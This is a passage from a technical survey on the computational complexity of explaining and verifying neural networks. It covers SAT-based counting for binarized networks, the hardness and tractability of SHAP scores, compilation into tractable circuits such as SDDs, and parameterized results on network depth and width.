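Sampling is an impractical way to find which output a neuron gives more often when the split is nearly even. For a PARTITION neuron with 50 inputs, the more common output may exceed half of the input settings by only one. Detecting that difference would take more than 10³⁰ samples, although the truth table has only about 10¹⁵ rows.

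Sampling can also miss very rare outputs. If a network outputs 1 on one input in a trillion, all 18,445 samples will almost certainly give 0. The resulting estimate of zero is within one percentage point of the truth, but it would be badly misleading if those rare inputs were dangerous failures. After 18,445 zeros, we can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 1 in 6,000. Estimating a share of one in a million to within 10% of its value takes around 400 million samples, since we need to see the rare output about 400 times.

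### Counting with a solver

A SAT solver can search for rare inputs directly. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to count inputs for networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 and whose neurons each output a single bit. The program adds random XOR constraints, each requiring the number of 1s among some randomly chosen variables to be odd or requiring it to be even. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left for the solver to list, the program estimates the total by doubling their number once for each constraint.

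For example, the neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3 outputs 1 on five settings. If we require A and C to be equal, two of the five remain, and doubling that gives an estimate of 4. If we require them to differ, three remain, and the estimate is 6. The program repeats the process with new constraints to make a bad estimate less likely.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set the program to give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate should usually lie between 556 and 1,800. Unlike plain sampling, the program works just as well for rare outputs. Its accuracy doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the program relies on a SAT solver that can take exponential time.

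Older methods translate each neuron into many clauses with extra variables, and a network of a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues instead give the solver one constraint per neuron, which requires the output to be 1 exactly when at least k inputs have the value that favours 1. The solver only has to track how many inputs have that value and how many are still undecided.

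Their program also produces a certificate, which records how many XOR constraints it used and which solutions it found. A separate checker, formally proven correct, confirms these solutions, has the solver prove that there are no others, and checks that proof. These checks guard against programming errors, though the 80% still depends on the random choices. During development, they exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would have had trouble finding.

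The benchmark has 960 queries, each asking how many inputs within a certain number of flips of a given input get a different answer. At least one such input exists in 835 of them, so a count is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

| Within the time limit | Clause translation | One constraint per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Queries counted | 663 | 832 |
| Queries counted and certified | 41 | 827 |

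The older method often finished counting but could rarely certify the result, because its certificates must list the values of all the extra variables. On the queries that both methods certified, the new one was 218 times faster on average. The results cover only this special kind of network, and an answer within a factor of 1.8 is rough.

### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each input a score for how much it contributed to a decision. One of the most widely used scores is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It treats the inputs as players in a game and is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperated.

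For a set S of inputs, let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others are random. Now reveal the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change in v when its value is revealed. An input's SHAP score is its average credit over all n! possible orders. Grouping the orders by the set S that comes before input i gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

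where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i.

If every setting of the inputs is equally likely, v(S) is the share of completions that give 1. For the neuron 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3 and the input A = B = C = 1, v is ⅝ when nothing is revealed.

| Order of revealing | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
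| B, C, A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| C, A, B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Average | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

B and C get the same score although C has twice the weight, because when A is 0 the neuron needs both of them.

The scores are averages over partly random inputs, so they may not agree with sufficient reasons. If A is 1 and B and C are 0, the only minimal sufficient reason is A = 1. But B has a score of −1/24, because revealing B = 0 before A and C makes an output of 1 less likely.

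### How SHAP scores depend on expected output

The credits in each row of the table add up to ⅜, the actual output of 1 minus the expected output of ⅝. In every model, the SHAP scores add up to the actual output minus the expected output, so anyone who can compute all the scores can also compute the expected output. For a Boolean function with equally likely settings, this means counting the settings that give output 1. Computing exact SHAP scores is therefore #P-hard for step neurons as well as for networks.

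*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves the converse for independent inputs, that a fast method for computing a model's expected output also gives a fast method for computing its SHAP scores. The formula contains exponentially many sets S, but sets of the same size have the same weight, so it is enough to know the sum of v over all sets of each size.

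To find these sums, we fix each input at its actual value with probability q and otherwise leave it random. The expected output is then a weighted average of v(S) over all sets, with weights that depend only on q and the size of S. We can compute it with a single expected-output query, because the inputs are still independent and only their probabilities have changed. In the example, q = ½ raises each input's probability of being 1 from ½ to ¾, and the expected output becomes 0.89, the average of v over all eight sets. Repeating this for enough values of q gives linear equations that we can solve for the sum for each size. To get one input's score, we do this for the other inputs twice, once with that input set to 1 and once with it set to 0, which takes about 2n expected outputs in total.

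For independent inputs, the question of which models have tractable SHAP scores is therefore the question of which have tractable expected outputs.

| Model | Exact SHAP scores with independent inputs |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | polynomial time |
| Decision trees, and forests that add up their trees' outputs | polynomial time |
| OBDDs, FBDDs and SDDs | polynomial time |
| Step neuron | #P-hard, but pseudo-polynomial with whole-number weights |
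| Logistic regression, giving a probability | #P-hard |
| Network of sigmoid neurons | #P-hard |
| Formula made of clauses | #P-hard |

Logistic regression is the surprise in this list, since it only applies a sigmoid to the output of a linear model. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove its hardness by a reduction from counting the solutions of a partition problem. An example shows how the sigmoid can conceal a count. Lower the threshold of 3A + B + 2C ≥ 3 to 2.5, which changes no output, and multiply everything by 6. The logistic regression

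σ(18A + 6B + 12C − 15)

is then close to 0 or 1 on every setting. Its average over the eight settings is 0.619, and 8 × 0.619 is 4.95, which rounds to the exact count of five. A large enough multiplier makes this work for any neuron with whole-number weights.

Scores are hard to compute for the probability but easy for the weighted sum inside the sigmoid. That sum is a linear model, so each input's score is its weight times the difference between its actual and average values. But these scores measure each input's contribution to the sum, not to the probability. For the neuron in the table, they are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so C ranks above B, although B and C are equally important to the output.

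### Inputs that depend on each other

Real inputs are seldom independent, and without independence SHAP scores can be hard to compute even when the expected output is easy to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that simplifying the model does not remove this difficulty. They consider a model that only outputs the value of one of its inputs. If the inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution in which the others all depend on that one, it is NP-hard to decide whether that input's SHAP score exceeds a given number.

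SHAP scores are also #P-hard to compute when the distribution is a fixed dataset, even for a model that just returns one of its inputs, although one pass over the rows gives the expected output. Conditioning makes the scores hard to compute, because v(S) averages over the rows that match the revealed values, and there are exponentially many sets of values to match. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that a popular polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, can't be corrected to give exact scores for this distribution.

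Many programs avoid conditioning by filling in the unrevealed inputs from any row of the dataset, even one that doesn't match the revealed inputs. This makes no difference if the inputs are independent, but otherwise it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man.

### Scores from a circuit

Two properties make a logic circuit's expected output easy to compute. A circuit is decomposable if the parts joined by each AND gate share no variables, and deterministic if at most one of the parts joined by each OR gate can be true at a time. If the inputs are independent, a program can then multiply probabilities at AND gates and add them at OR gates. For example, A ∨ (B ∧ C) computes the same function as the neuron above but isn't deterministic, so adding ½ and ¼ gives the wrong answer, ¾. The equivalent circuit A ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ C) is deterministic, and adding ½ and ⅛ gives the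 correct answer, ⅝.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes SHAP scores directly on such circuits. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) tests the algorithm on a network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. The network has 13 binary inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. Bertossi and León took 1.3 hours to compile it into a circuit with 18,671 nodes, then computed the scores for 100 districts.

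| Method | Time for 100 districts |
|---|---|
| SHAP formula, using only the network's outputs | 7.7 hours |
| Algorithm on the circuit | 4.2 minutes |
| Algorithm on the circuit, including compilation | 1.4 hours |

At these speeds, compilation saves time overall after about 17 districts. But the comparison overstates the circuit's advantage. With 13 inputs, the truth table has only 8,192 rows, fewer than the circuit has nodes. A program that stores the table can compute v for every set with about 1.6 million additions (3¹³), which should take a fraction of a second per district. The formula's long running time therefore seems to come mostly from a slow implementation. Circuits would have a real advantage for networks that have too many inputs to tabulate but can still be compiled.

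The scores also rest on the unrealistic assumption that all 8,192 input settings are equally likely. For example, five of the inputs encode a district's location, and exactly one of them should be 1, but 27 of their 32 possible combinations break this rule. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between inputs, and suggest using logical constraints to account for them.

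### Bounding the scores with a verifier

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact scores without compiling the network. Their program, VeriSHAP, groups the sets S by whether they contain certain inputs. For each group, a neural network verifier finds lower and upper bounds on the credit that input i can receive. The program multiplies these bounds by the group's share of all possible orders and adds up the results to get guaranteed bounds on the score. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits a group in two by whether the sets contain another input.

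Consider A's score in the three-input example. Its credit is between 0 and 0.375 in every order, so these are the first bounds. In half of the orders, A comes before B and its credit is at least 0.25. In the other half, its credit is at most 0.25. Averaging the two halves narrows the bounds to between 0.125 and 0.3125, and splitting both groups by C gives the exact score of 0.208. (A real verifier's bounds may be looser than these.)

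In the worst case, the program has to split until every group contains a single set. But if the network behaves like a linear model throughout a group, A's credit is the same for every set in it, and the verifier's two bounds are equal. A model that is linear everywhere therefore needs no splitting. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so splitting can end early for them too.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a program that goes through every set, on networks trained on tabular data. ExactSHAP was faster for up to about a million sets (2²⁰) but ran out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to 2²⁵ sets, taking a median of 316 seconds on the largest such dataset. On a sonar dataset with 2⁶⁰ sets, it bounded every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but couldn't reach 1% in ten minutes.

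VeriSHAP did better on one image of a handwritten digit. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8 by 8 grid of blocks and set the unrevealed blocks to zero. There are 2⁶⁴ possible sets of revealed blocks, but VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of those sets.

Most people estimate SHAP scores from a sample of sets. A single run of KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't indicate how far off its scores are. Repeating it 100 times to find out took 346 seconds for a network that classifies mushrooms, whereas VeriSHAP computed the exact scores in 25 seconds. With VeriSHAP's exact scores, researchers can also test estimators on larger problems than before. In one such test, the newer LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP.

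The number of sets is a poor predictor of VeriSHAP's running time. For the mushroom data, replacing the ReLUs with tanh, which has no linear pieces, increased the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds. VeriSHAP couldn't find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs (hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news). Boetius and colleagues say that users can recognise such cases from the first bounds.

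## Compiling a whole network into a tractable circuit

A verifier has to run a new search for nearly every question about a network. Compiling the whole network into a tractable circuit would avoid this. Shi and colleagues do this in two stages. They first compile each neuron into its own circuit and connect these circuits the way the neurons are connected, which gives one circuit with the same truth table as the network. That circuit is usually still hard to analyse, so they then convert it into a tractable one, on which many questions take a single pass to answer.

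The "exclusive or" network shows why the second stage is necessary. Its first two neurons compute h = A ∨ B and k = A ∧ B, and its last computes h ∧ ¬k. Connecting the three and moving the "not" down to the variables gives

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B).

This formula is correct and short, but it is made of clauses, and deciding whether such a formula can be true is SAT. After the first stage, the question is about a circuit instead of a network, but it is still hard.

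### Decomposability makes satisfiability easy

The parts joined by an AND gate in a decomposable circuit share no variables, so they can't conflict. For example, in (A ∨ B) ∧ (C ∨ ¬D), any setting of A and B that satisfies the first part can be combined with any setting of C and D that satisfies the second. The formula (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B is not decomposable, and its three parts can't all be true together, although each can be true on its own.

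A program can therefore decide whether a decomposable circuit ever outputs 1 by working up from the variables. It marks every variable and every negated variable as satisfiable. It marks an AND gate if all its inputs have marks, and an OR gate if at least one does. The program processes each wire once, so it runs in time linear in the size of the circuit.

A similar pass through the circuit computes the minimum change. Each variable or negated variable gets the value 0 if it is true for the input in question and 1 if it isn't. An AND gate adds its inputs' values, and an OR gate takes the lowest. The value at the top is the smallest number of flips needed to make the circuit output 1. If the output is already 1, the pass must be run on a circuit for the opposite function.

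### Determinism makes counting easy

Counting needs determinism as well, just as computing SHAP scores on a circuit does: at most one of the parts joined by each OR gate can be true at a time. The three-input network that outputs 1 if A is 1 or if B and C are equal has the deterministic circuit

A ∨ (¬A ∧ [(B ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C)]).

Multiplying shares at AND gates and adding them at OR gates gives ½ + ½ × (¼ + ¼) = ¾, the correct count of six settings out of eight. Without ¬A, the total would be 1, because the sum would count settings such as A = B = C = 1 twice. A single pass over a decomposable and deterministic circuit therefore gives the exact count.

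Every OBDD has both properties. A node that tests x and continues to N₁ or N₀ is equivalent to the circuit (x ∧ N₁) ∨ (¬x ∧ N₀). The two sides of the ∨ can't both be true, and x doesn't appear in N₁ or N₀. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) notes that this rewriting takes linear time.

### Branching on several variables at once

Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, or SDDs, for the second stage. A node of an OBDD branches on one variable, whereas an SDD, as *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, branches on several variables at once and puts some of their settings into the same group. A binary tree with the variables at its leaves determines which variables go together. At each branching of that tree, the SDD has the form

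(F₁ ∧ G₁) ∨ … ∨ (Fₖ ∧ Gₖ),

where the F's depend only on the variables to the left and the G's only on those to the right. Exactly one F is true for each setting of the left variables, so the circuit is both decomposable and deterministic.

For the three-input network, put B and C on the left and A on the right. The four settings of B and C fall into two groups:

[(B = C) ∧ true] ∨ [(B ≠ C) ∧ A].

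An SDD is easy to negate because we keep the F's and negate only the G's. In this example, the negation is (B ≠ C) ∧ ¬A. If all three inputs are 1, it takes one flip to make B and C differ and another to set A to 0, so the minimum change is 2.

For some functions SDDs are exponentially smaller than OBDDs, as Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) note in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*.

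A program builds an SDD bottom-up. It starts with the variables and combines finished SDDs two at a time, following the gates of the circuit. To join two SDDs with AND, it takes every pair of groups, one from each, and keeps the pairs that overlap. The right-hand sides of each remaining pair are joined by AND in the same way. In the "exclusive or" circuit, the two clauses with A on the left are

[A ∧ true] ∨ [¬A ∧ B] and [A ∧ ¬B] ∨ [¬A ∧ true].

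The two A groups overlap and give ¬B, the two ¬A groups overlap and give B, and the mixed pairs are impossible. The result is (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which is tractable.

Combining two SDDs with 10 and 20 groups at the top gives an SDD with at most 200 groups at the top. More generally, the new circuit is at most about as large as the product of the two old sizes, so each step takes polynomial time. Most programs also merge groups with the same right-hand side, which keeps the SDD unique for its tree but can make a single step exponential in the worst case. Even without merging, growth can compound over many steps. If each of 20 steps made the circuit ten times larger, the final circuit would have 10²⁰ times as many nodes as the initial one.

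Unless P = NP, no ordering of the steps can always keep the intermediate circuits small. Each clause of a formula has a small SDD, so if the combined circuits always stayed small too, this method would solve SAT in polynomial time. Even an unsatisfiable formula, whose final SDD is the constant "false", can require very large intermediate circuits.

### A case study on handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tried the method on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 16 by 16 pixels each, from the United States Postal Service (USPS) dataset. They trained small convolutional networks of step neurons, each to tell two digits apart. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, which makes the first stage easy.

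One network distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes, although its truth table has 2²⁵⁶ rows. For one image, just three pixels were a sufficient reason for the network's classification. Keeping those three and changing the rest of the picture produced images that fooled the network.

One eighth of all possible images contain the three pixel values in the short reason, so the network gives them all the same answer. Flipping at most three pixels puts these values into any image, so every image that the network assigns to the other digit has a minimum change of at most 3. Neither fact can be inferred from the test accuracy.

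Shi and colleagues also trained two networks to distinguish 1s from 2s. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but the average minimum change over all 2²⁵⁶ images was 11.77 for the first and 3.62 for the second. They call this average the model's robustness.

### Computing the average minimum change

Finding the minimum change for one input takes a single pass, but visiting every input to average the results is out of the question. Shi and colleagues instead work with whole sets of inputs, one distance at a time. Let pₖ be the share of inputs whose output stays the same under any k or fewer flips. Then

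average minimum change = p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …,

because an input with minimum change d counts once in each of the first d terms. To find p₁, a program takes the circuit for f and makes one copy for each input variable, with that variable and its negation swapped. The AND of the original and all the copies is true exactly for the inputs that give 1 and whose neighbours all give 1. It does the same for the inputs that give 0, and counts both sets. Repeating the step on the new circuits gives p₂, and so on until nothing is left.

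In the three-input network, only the assignments A = 1, B = C = 0 and A = B = C = 1 keep their output no matter which one input is flipped. So p₁ is 2/8, p₂ is 0 and the average is 1.25. With 256 inputs, each step can involve 256 AND operations for each output, and each operation may enlarge the circuits. A small SDD for the network therefore makes it possible to attempt this computation but doesn't guarantee that it will finish.

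For uncompiled networks, Shi and colleagues prove that the query is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as MajSAT. A short construction shows how the average can encode a count. The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, so flipping any one bit changes the output, and every input has a minimum change of 1. If we reverse the output on one input, that input has the same output as all its neighbours, and its minimum change becomes 2.

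Now take a formula Φ with n variables and make three copies of each. Start with the parity of all 3n copies, and reverse the output wherever the three copies of each variable agree and their common values make Φ true. Any two such places differ in at least three inputs, so the reversals don't interfere with each other. If s settings make Φ true, the average minimum change is exactly

1 + s/2³ⁿ.

A formula with three variables and two solutions gives 1 + 2/512. Anyone who could quickly compare the average with a chosen number could therefore tell whether more than half of the settings make Φ true.

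A theorem of Harper's on distances between sets of binary strings implies that if a function of 256 inputs gives both answers equally often, its average minimum change is at most about 6.9. A majority vote of all the pixels reaches that value. An average of 11.77 is possible only if the network gives the same answer on at least 90% of all possible images. Part of the gap between the two networks may therefore come from the first one strongly favouring one digit on images that look like noise. The exact averages show that the two networks are very different functions, which their accuracies don't show, but they don't establish which network is harder to fool on real digits.

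### Learning a diagram by asking questions

Some researchers compile only part of a network's behaviour, such as its outputs on images close to a given image. They have done this mostly for binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are single bits.

Shih, Darwiche and Choi adapted Dana Angluin's method for learning automata. Their program proposes an OBDD, and a SAT solver searches the chosen region for an input on which the diagram and the network give different outputs. If the solver finds one, the program runs the network on further inputs to find where the diagram needs another node. When the solver proves that no such input remains, the diagram matches the network exactly on that region.

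This method is slow because it treats the network largely as a black box. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report in *BDD4BNN* that learning a diagram with n nodes over m variables takes n calls to the solver and 6n² + n log m runs of the network. They describe the networks this method can handle as toys, with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs.

One test region contained every 8-by-8-pixel image within five pixel flips of a drawing of a smile. The method took 7.1 hours to learn a diagram with 12,297 nodes. According to the formula, learning a diagram of that size can require about 900 million runs of the network. The region contains only 8.3 million images, so running the network on every one would have taken less computation.

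### Building diagrams layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues' program, BDD4BNN, uses the network's structure instead. A binarized neuron outputs 1 if at least k of its n inputs favour that output, so its OBDD needs only about k(n − k) nodes. At the output layer, the network outputs a class if it beats every other class. With ten digits, that takes nine comparisons per digit, or 90 in total.

The program builds a diagram for each layer that relates its inputs to its outputs, then joins the diagrams and removes the hidden variables. It starts from a diagram of the chosen region and, at each layer, considers only the values that the previous layer can produce. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show that their improved program, BNNQuanalyst, took less than a second for one network with 100 inputs and a region of two flips. Without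 the restriction to values the previous layer can produce, it ran out of time or memory.

In the table, 36:15:10:10 means 36 inputs, hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, and ten classes. Each time is for the fastest setting. Where there were several images, it is the average over those that finished.

| Program | Network | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD compiler of Shi and colleagues | 256 inputs, two classes | all | 5,900 nodes |
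| Learning by queries | 64:5:2 | within 5 flips of the smile | 12,297 nodes, 7.1 hours |
| BNNQuanalyst | 64:5:2 | within 5 flips of the smile | 13,127 nodes, under 0.1 seconds |
| BNNQuanalyst | 36:15:10:10 | all | 153 million nodes, 111 seconds |
| BNNQuanalyst | 64:10:10 | all | unfinished after 8 hours |
| BNNQuanalyst | 784:100:10 | within 4 flips of an image | 33 minutes, one image in ten failed |
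| BNNQuanalyst | 784:50:50:50:50:10 | within 5 flips of an image | 4.5 minutes |

The number of inputs does not reliably predict the size of the diagram. The network with 36 inputs needed 26,000 times as many nodes as the one with 256. The formats and the numbers of classes differ, but the main reason is probably that the 256-input network is convolutional, while every neuron in the 36-input network is connected to the whole previous layer. The 36-input network was also only 27% accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of neurons in each layer affects how hard a network is to compile more than the number of layers does.

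Even a region of a few flips can be large. An image with 784 pixels has about 16 billion neighbours within four flips and 2.4 trillion within five, and the diagrams clearly outperform trying every image in regions of this size. They also give exact counts. In the 2021 tests, a network with 100 inputs misclassified an average of 1,806 of the 5,051 images within two flips of a test image, while NPAQ, an approximate counter based on SAT, estimated 875.

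That comparison was unfair to NPAQ. The 2021 experiments counted every image that the network didn't classify as the correct digit, whereas NPAQ counts images that the network classifies differently from the original image. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues adopted NPAQ's definition, and the two tools' average counts then differed by at most 7.4%. BNNQuanalyst was still 3 to 2,389 times faster than NPAQ.

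### How far this is from networks in use

BNNQuanalyst can describe the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons only near one image at a time, even though that network has just 79,000 or so weights of one bit each. Networks for photographs have tens of millions of weights with many bits each, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than a million bits. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods based on decision diagrams could handle only binarized networks in 2023, not those whose values have several bits.

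Newer results have not closed the gap. In 2025, Brassart and Simon needed 45 minutes to compile their network with 25 inputs and ten hidden neurons. General-purpose compilers have improved by giving up some of the structure of SDDs. They produce d-DNNF circuits, which are decomposable and deterministic but don't have to follow a single variable tree. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) names C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD as the leading compilers. They work top-down, by choosing a variable, setting it to 0 and then to 1, and compiling what remains in each case.

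*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that the compiler d4 can handle formulas too large for any SDD compiler, such as the rules of 6 by 6 Sudoku, but not yet those of the ordinary 9 by 9 puzzle. The circuits d4 produces have a freer structure than SDDs, which makes them harder to combine with other circuits.

A new compiler from Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, is considerably faster than earlier ones and handles more than two classes, but it compiles Bayesian networks, not neural ones. Its circuits are OR-decomposable, meaning that the parts joined by each OR gate share no variables. This makes it easy to find sufficient reasons, as their example formula shows:

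(D ∨ ¬E) ∧ (¬D ∨ ¬E ∨ F).

Suppose D = 1, E = 0 and F = 1. A set of these values guarantees a clause only if it makes one of the clause's literals true. We can therefore delete ¬D, which is false for this input, leaving (D ∨ ¬E) ∧ (¬E ∨ F). A sufficient reason must make both clauses true, so the minimal ones are E = 0 alone and D = 1 with F = 1. The deletion takes linear time on any OR-decomposable circuit, and we can efficiently convert an OBDD into such a circuit of the same size. Finding the shortest reason can still be hard, as it is for decision trees.

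Much recent work on binarized networks avoids compilation. Yang and colleagues extend a SAT solver, while *On integer programming for the binarized neural network verification problem* (2025) adds constraints to an integer program. The added constraints allow it to check larger changes to the input than earlier integer programs could. Yang and colleagues note that verifiers based on bounds handle much larger and more general networks than exact methods for binarized ones, although these verifiers have repeatedly given wrong answers in competitions.

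### Which models have small translations

Better compilers cannot remove the obstacle entirely, because some networks have no small tractable circuit. *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) shows which kinds of model can be translated into which others without an exponential increase in size. The table gives some of the results. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, and boosted trees are a forest whose trees have weights. DNNF is the family of all decomposable circuits, which includes OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs.

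| From | To | Always possible in polynomial size? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of step neurons | binarized network | yes |
| Boosted trees or random forest | network | yes |
| Random forest | single decision tree | no, for example the majority function |
| Boosted trees | random forest | no, if the weights have many digits |
| Network | boosted trees | no, for example parity |
| DNNF circuit | boosted trees | no, for example parity |
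| Random forest or network | DNNF circuit | no, for example certain formulas made of clauses |

The result in the last row limits what can be compiled. Its proof turns a formula with m clauses into a random forest. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and −1 otherwise, and m − 1 more trees always output −1. The forest outputs 1 when the trees' total is at least 0. If every clause is true, the total is m − (m − 1) = 1. Each false clause lowers it by 2, so a single one makes it negative. The forest therefore computes the formula, and a network can compute the forest. Some such formulas have only exponentially large DNNF circuits, so the same is true of some forests and some networks, even if P = NP.

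The first row means that weights with many digits give a network no great advantage over weights of −1 and 1, which may seem surprising. A connection with weight 3 is easy to replace by three connections of weight 1, each from its own copy of the original neuron. A weight with 50 digits would need far too many copies, so de Colnet and Marquis use a more complicated construction that adds layers and may be impractical.

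If random forests can be translated quickly into neural networks, any question that is NP-hard for forests is also NP-hard for networks. De Colnet and Marquis apply this to nine explanation and verification queries already known to be NP-hard for random forests.

### When compiling is worth the cost

Even slow compilation can save time overall if there are enough questions. If compiling takes time C, and each question takes time q on the circuit and s without it, compilation saves time after C/(s − q) questions. De Colnet and Marquis note that there can be many explanation queries, because every decision may need one.

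When a verifier can check one sufficient reason in seconds, s is small and compilation is rarely worthwhile. It is more useful for counts, averages and comparisons, where the alternatives are slow or inexact. In one of the larger tests in 2023, on networks with 100 inputs, BNNQuanalyst took an average of 21 minutes on a single processor core, including less than five seconds to count on the finished diagram. Further questions about the same region, such as how many of the changed answers are 3s, would take about as little time as that count.

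An owner can use an SDD for the whole input space to answer questions about any image, but can use a diagram for one region only for images in that region. BNNQuanalyst can extend a region by one flip without starting again, because it builds a diagram only for the new inputs and adds it to the old one. Retraining the network changes the function, so the owner then has to compile it again.

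## Which limits on a network's shape make questions tractable

The number of inputs is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to analyse. Researchers look for better predictors using parameterized complexity, a branch of complexity theory. It expresses running time in terms of the length n of the problem and a second number k, the parameter, which might be the number of layers, the number of neurons in a layer or the number of flips allowed. If running time grows exponentially only in k, large problems remain feasible as long as k is small.

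### Vertex cover and clique

Barceló and colleagues introduce the idea with two NP-complete graph problems. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether some k nodes together touch every edge, and clique is the problem of deciding whether some k nodes are all connected to each other.

To find a vertex cover of at most k nodes, a program picks any edge that no chosen node touches. One end of that edge must be in the cover, so the program tries each end in turn and repeats the step with the remaining edges. It makes at most k choices with two options each, so the number of steps is about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph. For 1,000 nodes and k = 10, the program tries at most 1,024 combinations instead of the 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten nodes.

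Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the clique problem. Lance Fortnow's example, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300.

Both problems are minimum-change questions about networks with one hidden layer. Each node of the graph has an input, and each edge has a hidden unit connected only to the inputs for its two endpoints. All inputs start at 0.

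| Problem | Hidden unit for the edge between i and j | The network outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | relu(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ) | the units add up to 0 |
| Clique | relu(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) | the units add up to at least k(k − 1)/2 |

In the clique network, the sum counts the edges between chosen nodes, and k nodes have k(k − 1)/2 edges between them only if they are all connected. In each network, k flips can change the output exactly when the graph has the corresponding cover or clique. The two networks have the same shape and equally small weights, but allowing only a few flips makes the question easy only for the cover network.

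Parameterized complexity has its own classes for such differences.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FPT (fixed-parameter tractable) | solvable in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c doesn't depend on k | vertex cover |
| XP | solvable in time n^f(k), so the exponent may grow with k | clique, by trying every set of k nodes |
| W[1]-hard | probably not in FPT | clique |
| para-NP-hard | NP-hard even when k is a constant | SAT, with k the length of the longest clause |

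W[1] is the first in a series of classes, followed by W[2] and so on, each probably harder than the one before. Minimum change is in XP when k is the number of flips, because a program can try every set of k inputs. It is also W[1]-hard, as the clique network shows, even with one hidden layer and two inputs per hidden unit.

### Depth

Minimum change is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and for networks with a hundred, so ordinary complexity classes can't rank networks by depth. Barceló and colleagues find a difference by taking the number of flips as the parameter and comparing networks with circuits of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. For each t, the standard problem for the class W(Maj)[t] is, roughly, to decide whether setting k inputs to 1 can make a circuit with t layers of these gates output 1.

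Networks and majority circuits can simulate each other, but the simulation needs extra layers. Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change for networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. For t = 1, this places the problem for 6-layer networks in W(Maj)[10]. The theorem gives hardness for the next class up, W(Maj)[11], only at 36 layers. If each class in the series is strictly larger than the one before, which nobody has proved, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

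The gap comes from the two translations, and it widens as the networks get deeper. The theorem compares 12 layers with 54, and 33 layers with 117. It doesn't cover 12 layers against 50, or whether adding one layer makes a difference. Shallow networks can still be hard to explain, since the clique network has a single hidden layer.

The theorem also limits the number of digits in each weight to about the logarithm of the number of neurons. A majority gate has no weights, so the simplest way for it to imitate a weight of 3 is to read the same value three times, which is practical only for small weights. The limit is mild for large networks, since a million neurons allow about 20 binary digits per weight. The unproven assumption and the large constants are better reasons not to apply the result to the networks people train.

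### Width

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, found that width matters more than depth in how hard it is to compute exact SHAP scores for binarized networks. They studied the version of SHAP that fills in unrevealed inputs without conditioning on the revealed ones. Even with one hidden layer, the scores are NP-hard to compute, because one hidden neuron per clause is enough to encode a formula. If the number of neurons per layer is capped at a fixed value, the scores can be computed in polynomial time for any number of layers.

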